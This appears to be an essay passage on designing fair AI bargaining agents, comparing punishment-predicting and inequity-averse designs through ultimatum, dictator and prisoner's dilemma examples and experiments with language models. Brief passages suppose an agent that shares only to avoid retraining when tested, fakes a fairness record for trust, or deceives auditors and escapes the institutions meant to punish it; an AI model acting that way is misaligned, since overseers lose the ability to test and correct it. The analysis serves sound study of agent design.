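Agents running OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time and contributed about 5 tokens out of 20. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length, almost always chose that group and contributed nearly 19. o3-mini, also a reasoning model, always chose it at its medium setting but contributed only 11. If agents can choose whether to join a group with sanctions, those that most need deterring may stay out.

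Punishment also requires someone willing to carry it out. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o gave up some of its own payoff to punish a player who had harmed a third party in 98 of 100 trials, while o1 did so in 59. Reasoning models do not always punish less, since DeepSeek's punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart. But an enforcer that values only its own payoff has no reason to reduce it by punishing unless somebody rewards it for doing so.

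The reply also depends on the institution staying more powerful than the agents it governs. An agent that could deceive the auditors, take back its deposit or gain control of the court would be like Gyges, who took over the authority that would have punished him. Institutions give people more time and more ways to keep deterrence working, but they don't make the fourth premise false for an agent of unlimited power.

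### When a built-in motive fails

The argument doesn't apply to an inequity-averse agent, because its motive doesn't depend on punishment. But that motive may be too weak to prevent every harmful act, even with a guilt weight above one half. Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.6 can gain 100 by an act that costs someone else 10, but can't share any of the gain. If the two started out equal, the agent ends up 110 ahead. The guilt penalty is 66, so the act is still worth 34 to the agent.

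Later training may also remove the fairness motive, which an agent that only predicts punishment doesn't have. If a developer trains a model to earn as much as possible, and generosity reduces its earnings, training will tend to make it less generous.

Affonso's comparison of successive models gives some indirect evidence that cooperative behaviour can disappear between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. Cooperation rose in Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. These are different models, not one model before and after extra training, so the figures don't show what caused the changes. They do show that a customer who upgrades can't count on the new model being as cooperative as the old one.

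A developer can check for this by running dictator games after each round of training, but the developer is also a possible punisher. An anticipating agent that expects to be retrained if it keeps all the money has a good reason to share, even though the recipient can't punish it. The test distinguishes the two designs only if the agent believes that nobody will act on the result.

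## New partners, stakes and payoffs

Even when people can still punish an agent, it may meet partners, sums of money or goods unlike those it was trained on. Such a difference between training conditions and later ones is called distribution shift. The two designs are vulnerable to different shifts because an anticipating agent has to predict how people will react to an offer, while an inequity-averse agent has to estimate what each party would gain from it.

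### When people react differently

Suppose an anticipating agent learned to bargain among people who all accept a share of 0.2 and reject anything lower. It offers 0.2 and keeps 0.8. It then meets people with the acceptance curve from the earlier examples, F(s) = 2.5s up to a share of 0.4. Only half of them accept 0.2, so the agent now earns 0.4 on average. They would all accept 0.4, which would earn the agent 0.6.

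The agent's mistake costs the responders more than it costs the agent. The responders receive 0.1 on average, whereas a well-informed agent would have given them 0.4, so they lose 0.3. The agent loses 0.2, and half of the money goes to nobody.

The agent expected no rejections, so any rejection is evidence of its mistake. It will probably get one soon, because the chance that five people in a row accept its offer is about 3 per cent. A rejection gives the agent a reason to try larger offers, though it doesn't show which offer would have been best.

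If the agent instead moves from the demanding population to the easy-going one, it offers 0.4 to people who would accept 0.2. It earns 0.6 when it could have earned 0.8, and its partners get the difference. The agent doesn't notice the mistake because its partners accept every offer, as it predicted.

An inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 offers half to both populations and earns 0.5 from each. That is less than a well-informed anticipating agent earns, but more than the 0.4 the misinformed one earns. The inequity-averse agent doesn't need to know the acceptance curve as long as people accept equal splits, as all the Kenyan farmers and American students did.

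### Larger sums

The amount of money at stake can change the acceptance curve. Most experiments have found little effect, but few have used very large sums, and proposers seldom make the low offers needed to detect an effect. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in Northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of work, and worded the instructions to encourage low offers.

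Responders were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a short summary of the experiment, reports that they rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income. When it was about a year's income, they rejected only one of 24 offers, even though the average offer was a smaller percentage of the sum. With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could be as high as 20 per cent.

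An anticipating agent trained on small sums may therefore be too generous with large ones. An agent that has learned to offer 40 per cent would offer 4,000 dollars out of 10,000. If everyone would accept 2,000 at those stakes, it would give away 2,000 dollars more than necessary in every deal.

Human proposers may make the same mistake, if it is one. In Indonesia, Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used sums of up to three times an average participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers hardly changed their offers. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* suggests that this is because larger sums make both generosity and rejection more costly, and people become more cautious when they have more to lose. Dictators don't risk rejection, and the same meta-analysis found that they give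 slightly less when the stakes are higher. An agent that copied human offers would also copy this caution, but one that maximises its average payoff wouldn't need it.

An agent that uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula ranks its options the same way when the sums are larger, because multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 also multiplies the penalties by 1,000. With other penalties, the agent's choices can depend on how its designer measures the gap. The agent described earlier, whose penalty grows with the square of the gap, offers 40 dollars out of 100. If its designer measures the gap as a fraction of the sum, it offers 40 per cent of any amount. If the designer measures the gap in dollars, with the penalty set to give the same offer at 100 dollars, the agent keeps 20 dollars more than its partner whenever the sum allows. It then offers 4,990 dollars out of 10,000 and nothing out of 10. A test that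 used only 100-dollar games wouldn't reveal the difference.

### When people know the proposer is a machine

An agent that learns from games between people also has to allow for not being a person. Early evidence suggested that being a machine would help it. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* describes a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which unfair offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula than the same offers from computers. This brain region is more active when people reject offers. People also reacted more negatively to low offers from humans. If so, a machine that learned its acceptance curve from human games would offer more than it needed to.

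Newer experiments suggest the opposite. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two from 2025. Dvorak and colleagues found that people raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI system than from a human, but less likely to reject high ones.

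Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how appropriate each whole-pound division of 10 pounds was in a dictator game. Some participants read that a person had chosen the division, and others that a person had left the choice to a language model. The researchers paid a bonus for matching the most common rating, to discourage participants from giving their own opinions.

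Both groups rated the equal split highest, but people rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when a language model had made them, including every division that favoured the dictator. The largest difference, for a gift of 4 pounds, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. They did not consider it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than from a person, but they did for offers of more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest this is because such a high offer seems unfair to the person the model represents.

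These ratings don't show how often people would actually reject the offers. Niszczota and Antoniou also point out that their experiment had a single round, while Borthakur and colleagues used a repeated game. A designer therefore can't assume that being a machine shifts the acceptance curve in a particular direction. If people do act on these ratings, acceptance could even fall for the most generous offers. That would undermine Katz and Kraus's simplifying assumption that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept a larger one.

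The curve can also shift for reasons the agent can't observe. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sad people rejected unfair offers more often than happy or neutral people did. Tak and colleagues found a similar effect when they induced sadness or disgust in a small language model, Qwen3-4B. They also found that letting models reason before answering generally moved their choices closer to maximising expected value. If that carries over to bargaining, a machine responder could start accepting lower offers because someone turned on reasoning.

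### When a gift is worth less to the recipient

So far, a dollar the agent gives away has been worth a dollar to the recipient. In practice, the recipient may lose part of it to bank charges or have little use for the goods being divided.

Suppose nobody can reject the agent's offer, and each unit it gives is worth k units to the recipient. An agent that gives away s keeps 1 − s, and the recipient gains ks. While the agent is ahead, its utility is

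(1 − s) − β(1 − s − ks) = (1 − β) + [β(1 + k) − 1]s

Giving raises this utility only if the guilt weight satisfies

β > 1/(1 + k)

An agent that meets this condition keeps giving until the two payoffs are equal. That happens when 1 − s = ks, so it gives away 1/(1 + k) of what it has.

| Value of each unit to the recipient (k) | Guilt weight needed to share | Gift from an agent with a weight of 0.6 | What the recipient gains |
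|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | Above 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Above 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

As k falls from 1 to two thirds, the agent with a weight of 0.6 gives away more to make up for the loss in value, but when k is below two thirds it gives nothing.

An agent could reasonably give less when part of every gift is wasted. At k = 0.5, it would have to give away two thirds of its money to make the payoffs equal, leaving each side with one third and destroying the rest. But this agent doesn't reduce its gifts gradually as the waste increases. It gives someone who loses 30 per cent of each gift to charges enough to end up with as much as it keeps, but gives nothing to someone who loses 40 per cent.

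The agent's motive hasn't changed, and it has estimated the payoffs correctly. A tester who had only seen it divide cash would probably conclude that it shares equally, and would be wrong about how it treats other goods.

### Payoffs that the agent can't see

The agent can also get k wrong. If it believes that k is 1 when k is really 0.5, it gives away half. It keeps 0.5 and the recipient gains 0.25, but it calculates that the two amounts are equal. If it believes that k is 0.5 when k is really 1, it gives nothing to someone who would have received the full value of every dollar. In both cases the agent acts on its dislike of inequality but measures the inequality incorrectly.

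In Hughes and colleagues' games, every agent could see everyone's score. An agent that deals with people usually sees only the money or goods it hands over. Suppose it divides 100 dollars equally with someone who has spent 30 dollars on travel to complete the deal. The agent gains 50 dollars and the person gains 20. If the agent had known about the travel, it would have given the person 65 dollars, and each would have gained 35. People may not think to mention costs like this one, and some will misreport their payoffs on purpose.

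Even with complete information, the designer would still have to decide what should be equal. Suppose the agent's client worked six hours on a job, another person worked three, and the job paid 90 dollars. Equal payments would give each person 45 dollars, but equal hourly pay would give the client 60 and the other person 30. If the client is rich and the other person is poor, equalising their wealth could mean giving the other person all 90 dollars.

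People seem to take both earnings and need into account when they divide money. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* cites experiments in which dictators gave less if they had earned the money, and others in which they gave less if the recipient started with more. Training an agent on equal splits of unearned money doesn't teach it how to weigh earnings against need, because both standards recommend the same split in those cases.

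The designer also has to decide whose payoffs count. An agent that bargains for a client could compare the other person's gain with the client's gain or with a payoff of its own, such as its fee. If it treats the client's money as its own, it may give some of it away without the client's agreement. Participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's second experiment seem to have objected to this kind of generosity.

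### Six language models in new conditions

Araujo and Uhlig asked the six language models in their ultimatum game to divide 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. Each model played for itself in some runs and advised a person in others, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times, starting afresh each time, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept, or would advise a person to accept.

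| Model | Average offer | Change for each tenfold increase in the sum (percentage points) | Change when the responder is a person (percentage points) | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 | +6.8 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 | +27.2 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | −1.8 | 10.0% |
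| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | +12.9 | 36.3% |

Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. GPT-5 mini's change was too small to distinguish from zero, and so was Llama 3.3's response to a human partner.

The offers behind these averages differed greatly between situations. Araujo and Uhlig's fitted estimates imply that DeepSeek offered people about half of the sum, whatever its size, but suggested offering about 10 per cent when it advised a person facing an AI. Its offers depended strongly on the stakes only when it played for itself against another AI, falling from 54 per cent of 10 dollars to about 6 per cent of 10,000. Gemma's average rose mainly because of its advice to people facing an AI, for which the fitted estimate rises from almost nothing at 10 dollars to more than 80 per cent at 10,000.

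Llama 3.3's offers depended most on whether it was playing for itself or advising a person. It offered about 72 points less when advising, so the offers it made for itself would poorly predict how it would divide a client's money.

GPT-5 mini's results show how much payoff an agent can lose by using a wrong acceptance curve. In one explanation, it wrote that a rational responder should accept any positive amount and recommended offering 1 per cent. When it played for itself, it gave up only about 8 per cent of the available payoff against an AI, but about 60 per cent against people. The second figure assumes that people reject any offer below 25 per cent. GPT-5 mini offered people more than it offered the AI, but usually less than that threshold.

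We can infer less about the models' motives from these offers. We would expect an anticipating agent to make lower offers at higher stakes, because it predicts that people will be less willing to reject them. Fehr and Schmidt's formula with fixed weights would not produce lower offers on its own, because it gives the same result at every scale. But a different penalty for inequality could, and the models could also have learned the pattern from text about bargaining.

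DeepSeek's equal offers to people fit both designs, since they could come from a prediction that people will reject less than half or from an aversion to inequality with people but not with machines. Its offers to other AIs are harder to explain. When DeepSeek was responding to another AI, its stated minimum fell from about 19 per cent at 10 dollars to about 9 per cent at 10,000. Its offers also fell as the stakes rose, but if these minimums estimate what other AIs would accept, it offered far more than it needed to at 10 dollars and slightly too little at 10,000.

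Mistral and Llama 3.2 offered more than half on average. An inequity-averse agent has no reason to do that when a dollar is worth the same to both sides. An anticipating agent would do it only if it expected responders to demand that much, and the minimum offers that the two models would accept averaged less than half. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite made them too generous, but they did not compare the models before and after that training.

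The researchers would need to run the same prompts as a dictator game to find out which models would share without the threat of rejection. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Which mistakes come to light

An anticipating agent that offers too little is usually the first to find out, because rejections lower the payoff it is trying to maximise. It doesn't need to be told the other person's costs or how much they valued the goods. If bank charges halve the value of its offers and people therefore reject more of them, the agent can learn the new acceptance curve without knowing about the charges.

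This correction is slower when deals are rare. An agent that negotiates thousands of small purchases and one large contract a year gets very little evidence about the contract, where a rejection costs the most. If it offers too much, its owner overpays and won't notice unless the agent occasionally tries a lower offer.

An inequity-averse agent that misjudges payoffs may never detect the error, which often harms the other person. More training won't help if the agent calculates its reward from the same wrong estimate, because it will treat an unequal outcome as equal and learn to repeat it.

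If people can reject the agent's offers, their rejections provide some evidence. Suppose the agent believes it is splitting the money equally, but each dollar is worth only 50 cents to the responder. The responder gains 0.25 and the agent gains 0.5, so accepting is worth 0.25 − 0.25α to a responder with envy weight α. Only someone with an envy weight above 1 would definitely reject, which is one person in ten under the weights Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

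Even so, the chance of at least one rejection in 20 deals would be about 88 per cent, and people very rarely reject a truly equal split. A designer could therefore have the agent check its estimate of the payoffs whenever someone rejects a supposedly equal offer. The agent would then be using rejections to learn what its offers are worth to people rather than how little it can offer them.

When nobody can reject an offer, the designer has to get this information from the recipients. Asking whether they are satisfied may not be enough, because someone who received 25 dollars' worth of goods may not know that the agent kept 50. The designer would need to compare what the recipients gained with what the agent recorded.

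## How each agent can be exploited

Someone who knows how an agent uses rejections or reported costs can mislead it on purpose. An agent's exploitability is how much someone else can gain at its expense by adapting to its behaviour.

### Rejecting offers to get better ones

An anticipating agent that learns from rejections gives people a reason to reject offers they would otherwise accept. Suppose it offers the same person 30 dollars out of 100 every week and raises its offer to 45 after four rejections in a row. The person loses 120 dollars by rejecting those four offers and then gets 15 dollars more every week, so rejecting them is profitable if the two deal with each other for more than 12 weeks in total.

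If the agent instead learns a single acceptance curve from thousands of people, one person's rejections barely change it, and strangers get most of the benefit. A person who cared only about money wouldn't reject offers to change the curve, but some people seem willing to.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people online to accept or reject 24 offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. Participants read that half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of 1 to 3 dollars than the others, but no more offers of 4 to 6 dollars. The test statistics imply that the two groups' acceptance rates for low offers differed by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Participants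 treated offers from the AI and from people alike.

The later session paid a bonus three times as large, so participants may have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment, with 339 people, added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected low offers about as often as the group who expected to face the AI themselves, and both differed by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation from a comparison group who were not training an AI. Both also accepted fewer of the fairer offers, probably because they rejected more offers of 4 dollars.

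Participants received 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a 3-dollar offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. People might be less willing to teach an AI by rejecting offers if each rejection cost them 30 dollars.

The change in behaviour can outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments. When they invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had previously trained one kept to their stricter standards. If this habit lasts, an agent that has learned to make these people higher offers is no longer mistaken about what they will accept.

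It is unclear how strategic these participants were. An early article from Washington University in St. Louis, where the researchers work, suggested that people gave up a little money to get better offers later. Kool was more cautious in the university's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, saying that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences.

A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports his caution. The researchers told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals, including their own in a later session. These participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them. Someone trying to exploit an agent could probably do it more damage than these participants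 would.

In the acceptance curve used earlier, everyone accepts offers of 0.4 or more. Suppose people who know they are training the agent act as if their minimums were 0.1 higher. Acceptance then becomes certain only at 0.5, and the agent's best offer rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The agent loses a tenth of the money in every deal, and because everyone accepts, it can't tell that a lower offer would have been enough. An inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 already offers half, so the extra rejections wouldn't change its behaviour.

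### Threatening to reject

A responder can also make a threat before the agent chooses its offer. Suppose the responder has signed a contract with a third party that makes it ruinous to accept less than a share t. The agent then gets nothing if it offers less than t, and keeps 1 − t if it offers t. An anticipating agent therefore pays any demand below the whole sum. If the responder credibly demands 99 dollars out of 100, the agent hands over 99.

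Envy puts a limit on what an agent will pay. If t is more than half, an agent that pays ends up 2t − 1 behind, so paying is worth

(1 − t) − α(2t − 1)

This is negative, and the agent refuses, when t is above

(1 + α) / (1 + 2α)

| Envy weight | Largest share the agent will pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything short of the whole sum |
| 0.467 (the human average) | 76% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 55% |

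The guilt weight doesn't appear in the formula, because an agent that pays more than half is never ahead. An agent with guilt but no envy is therefore as easy to extort as an anticipating agent, even though it treats powerless people much better.

An agent that feels envy can still be exploited. A responder who knows that the agent's envy weight is 0.5 can demand 74 dollars and get it. An envy weight of 5 prevents that, but the agent then refuses a demand for 60 dollars and loses the 40 it could have kept. If the agent represents a person, that person loses the money.

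Most threats are less certain than a binding contract, and an anticipating agent can defend itself by predicting which ones are bluffs. Suppose it knows that a bluffing responder would accept 40 dollars. It should pay a demand for 60 only if it thinks the threat has at least a one in three chance of being real. For a demand of 90, the chance must be at least five in six. Good predictions help the agent refuse bluffs, but they also make it more likely to pay when the threat is real.

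An agent that expects many more deals has another reason to refuse. If paying 90 dollars once leads the next ten people to make the same binding demand, it will earn 10 dollars from each of them instead of the 60 it could have earned. But refusing discourages other people only if they find out about it.

### Free-riding on guilt

People can also exploit a guilt-driven agent by benefiting from its cooperation and giving little back. Hughes and colleagues' guilt-driven agents needed a population of agents like themselves, probably because guilt stops once an agent falls behind. An agent that cleans the water while others eat apples soon has fewer apples than they do, so guilt no longer motivates it to clean.

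The repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector) shows how much a free-rider can gain. Suppose an agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy considers one round at a time and estimates its partner's chance of cooperating from the partner's record.

If that chance is q, cooperating is worth 3q to the agent. Defecting is worth 2q + (1 − q), because guilt reduces the 5 points for exploiting a cooperator to 2. Cooperating is better whenever q is above one half, so a partner can defect in almost half the rounds and the agent will still cooperate. The partner then earns nearly 4 points per round and the agent about 1.5, although both would earn 3 if the partner always cooperated.

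Adding an envy weight of 0.5 raises the agent's required cooperation rate to 78 per cent. This limits the free-rider to about 3.4 points per round, but also makes the agent give up sooner on an honest partner who has made a few mistakes.

### Claiming to have less

People can mislead an agent that equalises payoffs by hiding income or inventing costs.

Suppose an agent with a guilt weight above one half is dividing 100 dollars with someone who can't reject its offer. If the person claims to have spent c dollars on the deal, the agent gives them

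(100 + c) / 2

Each dollar of expenses a person claims therefore gets them another 50 cents. If the person in the earlier example had invented the 30 dollars of travel, they would gain 65 dollars and the agent 35. Someone who convincingly claims to have spent 100 dollars gets everything. The agent's envy doesn't protect it, because the agent calculates envy from the same false figures and believes the payoffs are equal.

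Lying about how little a gift is worth can backfire. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the agent gives about 60 dollars to someone who says each dollar is worth only 67 cents to them. If they say 60 cents, it gives them nothing, because it considers sharing too wasteful.

Lying to an inequity-averse agent costs a person nothing unless somebody checks the claim. Misleading an anticipating agent costs more. When nobody can reject its offer, it gives nothing, whatever the person claims. When people can reject, a claim matters only if it changes the agent's prediction of what they will reject, and they may have to turn down money to keep a false prediction in place.

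Occasional checks may be enough to deter false claims. Suppose an honest person would get 50 dollars and anyone caught lying gets nothing. A false claim of 30 dollars is then not profitable on average if the agent checks at least 23 per cent of claims, and a false claim of 100 dollars is not profitable if it checks at least half. Checking requires receipts or other evidence that the agent can verify, which would be unfair to people who had real costs but no proof.

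### How people treat cooperative machines

People take advantage of cooperative machines in at least some experiments. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played a single game for money with either another person or an AI. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The table shows how often people in the United States cooperated in this game and four others.

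| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken, where mutual defection is worst for both | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator costs money | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, final decision | 43% | 22% |

People generally expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person. In the trust game, 83 per cent of second players predicted that the AI would trust them, and 79 per cent predicted that a human would. They exploited AIs more often than humans, even though they knew their partner had just trusted them. In the reciprocity game, the partner had taken a risk to benefit the participant and had nothing extra to gain. Participants who then took everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

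The stag hunt helps to rule out a simple wish to beat machines as the reason people exploited the AI. A player who defected against a cooperating AI would have finished ahead of it but earned 50 points instead of the 100 from cooperating. Most people cooperated in this game, although they exploited the AI when doing so made them money.

The trust game provides the strongest evidence of exploitation. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game were significant only in one-sided tests, and people cooperated more than before when the chicken game was later repeated. In the trust game, people still exploited the AI when it was described in two new ways, one of which was that it earned money for an institution.

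An agent playing first can end the game and earn 30 points, or trust the other player and earn 70 if that player cooperates and nothing otherwise. Trusting therefore earns more on average only if more than 43 per cent of people cooperate. An anticipating agent trained on games between people would expect 75 per cent to cooperate, so it would trust the Americans in this experiment and earn only 24 points on average. With experience, it would stop trusting them.

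A guilt-driven agent would make the same choices, because the first player can never finish ahead, so guilt never applies. An agent with an envy weight of 0.5 would trust people only if it expected at least two thirds of them to cooperate.

The result may depend on the country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 56 per cent of the Japanese second players cooperated with an AI and 66 per cent with a person. An AI agent that trusted them would earn 39 points on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with AIs and people.

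Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The researchers conclude that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan, but their sample was too small to rule out that the 10-point gap in the trust game is real. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger. Both datasets date from 2021 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

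In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played prisoner's dilemmas with an artificial agent acting on behalf of a human, who could lose money if they exploited it. They cooperated with the agent as often as with other humans in one-shot games, but less often when the game was repeated. They were also more likely to defect when they expected it to cooperate. The one-shot result conflicts with that of Karpus and colleagues, but in both experiments people exploited agents they expected to cooperate.

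Newer systems that can talk may get better treatment, but a designer can't assume that conversation will prevent exploitation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cooperation was high, and at first comparable to that between humans in an earlier experiment. However, in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people playing with an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested.

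### Whether a visible motive pays

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that a fairness motive benefits the person who has it, provided others can see it. In his account, emotions such as guilt commit people to behave fairly even when they would gain by cheating. If these emotions are hard to fake, other people can recognise those who feel them and choose them as partners. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return can make deals that purely selfish people miss out on because nobody trusts them.

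Gauthier allowed for mistakes. Suppose that a proportion r of a population are conditional cooperators of his kind and the rest are selfish. Two cooperators recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise they both defect. A cooperator mistakes a selfish person for another cooperator with probability q. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above, the average payoffs are

cooperator: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

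selfish person: 1 + 4rq

The cooperators do better if

p/q > (1 + 3r) / (2r)

If half the population are cooperators, they must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If one person in ten is a cooperator, the ratio must be above 6.5. So if cooperators have an 80 per cent chance of recognising each other, their chance of being fooled must be below 32 per cent in the first population and below about 12 per cent in the second.

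An artificial agent's motive may be harder to recognise than a person's. A language model can claim to care about fairness without giving anything up, and an anticipating agent would do so whenever the claim brought it better deals. People can also misjudge agents that do contribute. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less to a shared effort.

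A record of fair behaviour is better evidence than a claim to be fair, but an anticipating agent can profit from building such a record if the reward is large enough. Suppose people trust any agent that has given away half of 100 dollars in each of ten dictator games. Faking fairness then costs 500 dollars, which is worthwhile for a selfish agent that expects to gain more than that from being trusted. A test expensive enough to deter fakers may also be too expensive for honest agents.

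Unlike people, software can be opened to inspection by an independent auditor, if the developer allows it. The auditor can check whether the reward used in training included a guilt penalty and whether the deployed version is the one that passed the tests. But the reward doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended policy, and the developer can change the agent later. Delegation can make a commitment more credible, because someone who hands a decision to a fixed program can't give in to temptation halfway through. The delegation study suggests that artificial agents could work this way, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

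An agent that everyone can see is fair benefits only if its partners reward fairness. In the trust game, when people moved first and depended on the AI's good behaviour, 78 per cent of the Americans trusted it, so an agent known to be fair can win business. But when the AI moved first, only 34 per cent returned its trust. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising AI systems as benevolent by default could encourage people to exploit them. Gauthier's cooperators avoid this problem because they don't cooperate with people they expect to cheat.

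### Making fairness conditional

An agent can combine the two designs by having both a model of how people will react and a fairness motive that depends on how its partner behaves. Hughes and colleagues also expected that solving problems such as exploitability at scale would take a hybrid approach.

One simple version multiplies the guilt weight by the proportion of past rounds in which the partner cooperated. An agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 then has an effective weight of 0.6 towards someone who always cooperates and 0.3 towards someone who cooperates half the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates only if its partner does so at least 77 per cent of the time. A free-rider can then earn about 3.5 points per round, down from nearly 4 against the unconditional agent, and the agent's own payoff rises from about 1.5 to 2.3.

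This gives nearly the same protection as an envy weight of 0.5 without giving the agent an incentive to reduce other people's payoffs. Because the agent averages its partner's past actions, it can also forgive. One accidental defection in ten rounds leaves the partner's record at 90 per cent, and the agent keeps cooperating.

The agent can use its model of reactions to identify when cooperation would benefit it, even if guilt is too weak to make it cooperate. If it predicts that a free-rider will start cooperating after a few rounds without its help, it can stop helping for those rounds and then resume. In the ultimatum game, guilt leads the agent to offer half to partners with good records, so they gain nothing by strategically rejecting lower offers. For other partners, it uses the acceptance curve to choose its offer.

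People can still exploit the combined agent by lying about payoffs, because it equalises whatever payoffs it believes. Without envy, it also still gives in to almost any credible threat. It needs a way to check claims and a limit on what it will pay. Someone can also cooperate in nine small deals to earn a good record and then cheat in a large one. Weighting each deal in the record by the money at stake would make that strategy more expensive, but it would not deter a stranger who plans to deal with the agent only once and so has no record to protect.

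Conditional fairness may not be best for everyone else, either. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* uses simulated populations to compare "Samaritan" AI agents, which help everyone, with "Discriminatory" ones, which help selectively. Samaritan agents can produce more cooperation among the simulated humans, even though they also help defectors. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 people and language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Agents that could communicate overcame people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines, and according to the title, it was the imperfectly fair ones that did so.

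The most serious new risk is to people who can't punish the agent. In the dictator game, an agent with a full weight of 0.6 gives half the money to someone with a 90 per cent record, because the effective weight is 0.54. At 80 per cent, the effective weight drops to 0.48, below the threshold of one half, and the person receives nothing. So a few misunderstandings, or false reports from a rival, could leave a powerless person with nothing. A designer could avoid this by making guilt depend on the partner's record only where the partner's choices can hurt the agent, and keeping the full weight when the agent alone decides who gets what.

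## Whether either agent does more than imitate fair outcomes

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. Kant argues that this honest service is not enough to show that the shopkeeper acts from duty, because overcharging would be bad for business and self-interest explains his prices just as well.

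The shopkeeper is an anticipating agent who predicts his customers accurately. Whether he is also fair depends on what "fair" means, and people who disagree about whether artificial agents are fair may mean different things by the word.

| Claim about an agent | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Its outcomes match those that people produce | Its offers in ordinary bargaining |
| The outcomes still match when incentives change | Its offers when nobody can punish it or the stakes are different |
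| An internal state about fairness causes the outcomes | Experiments that alter that state and see whether the offers change |
| It acts for the reasons that make an act fair | Its response when people's intentions, efforts or needs change |

An agent can satisfy a claim near the bottom of the table without satisfying those above it. If an agent sincerely tries to equalise payoffs but believes a false report about someone's costs, it acts for a good reason and still produces an unequal result. Matching human behaviour is also different from being fair, since people who divide the money in dictator games keep most of it on average.

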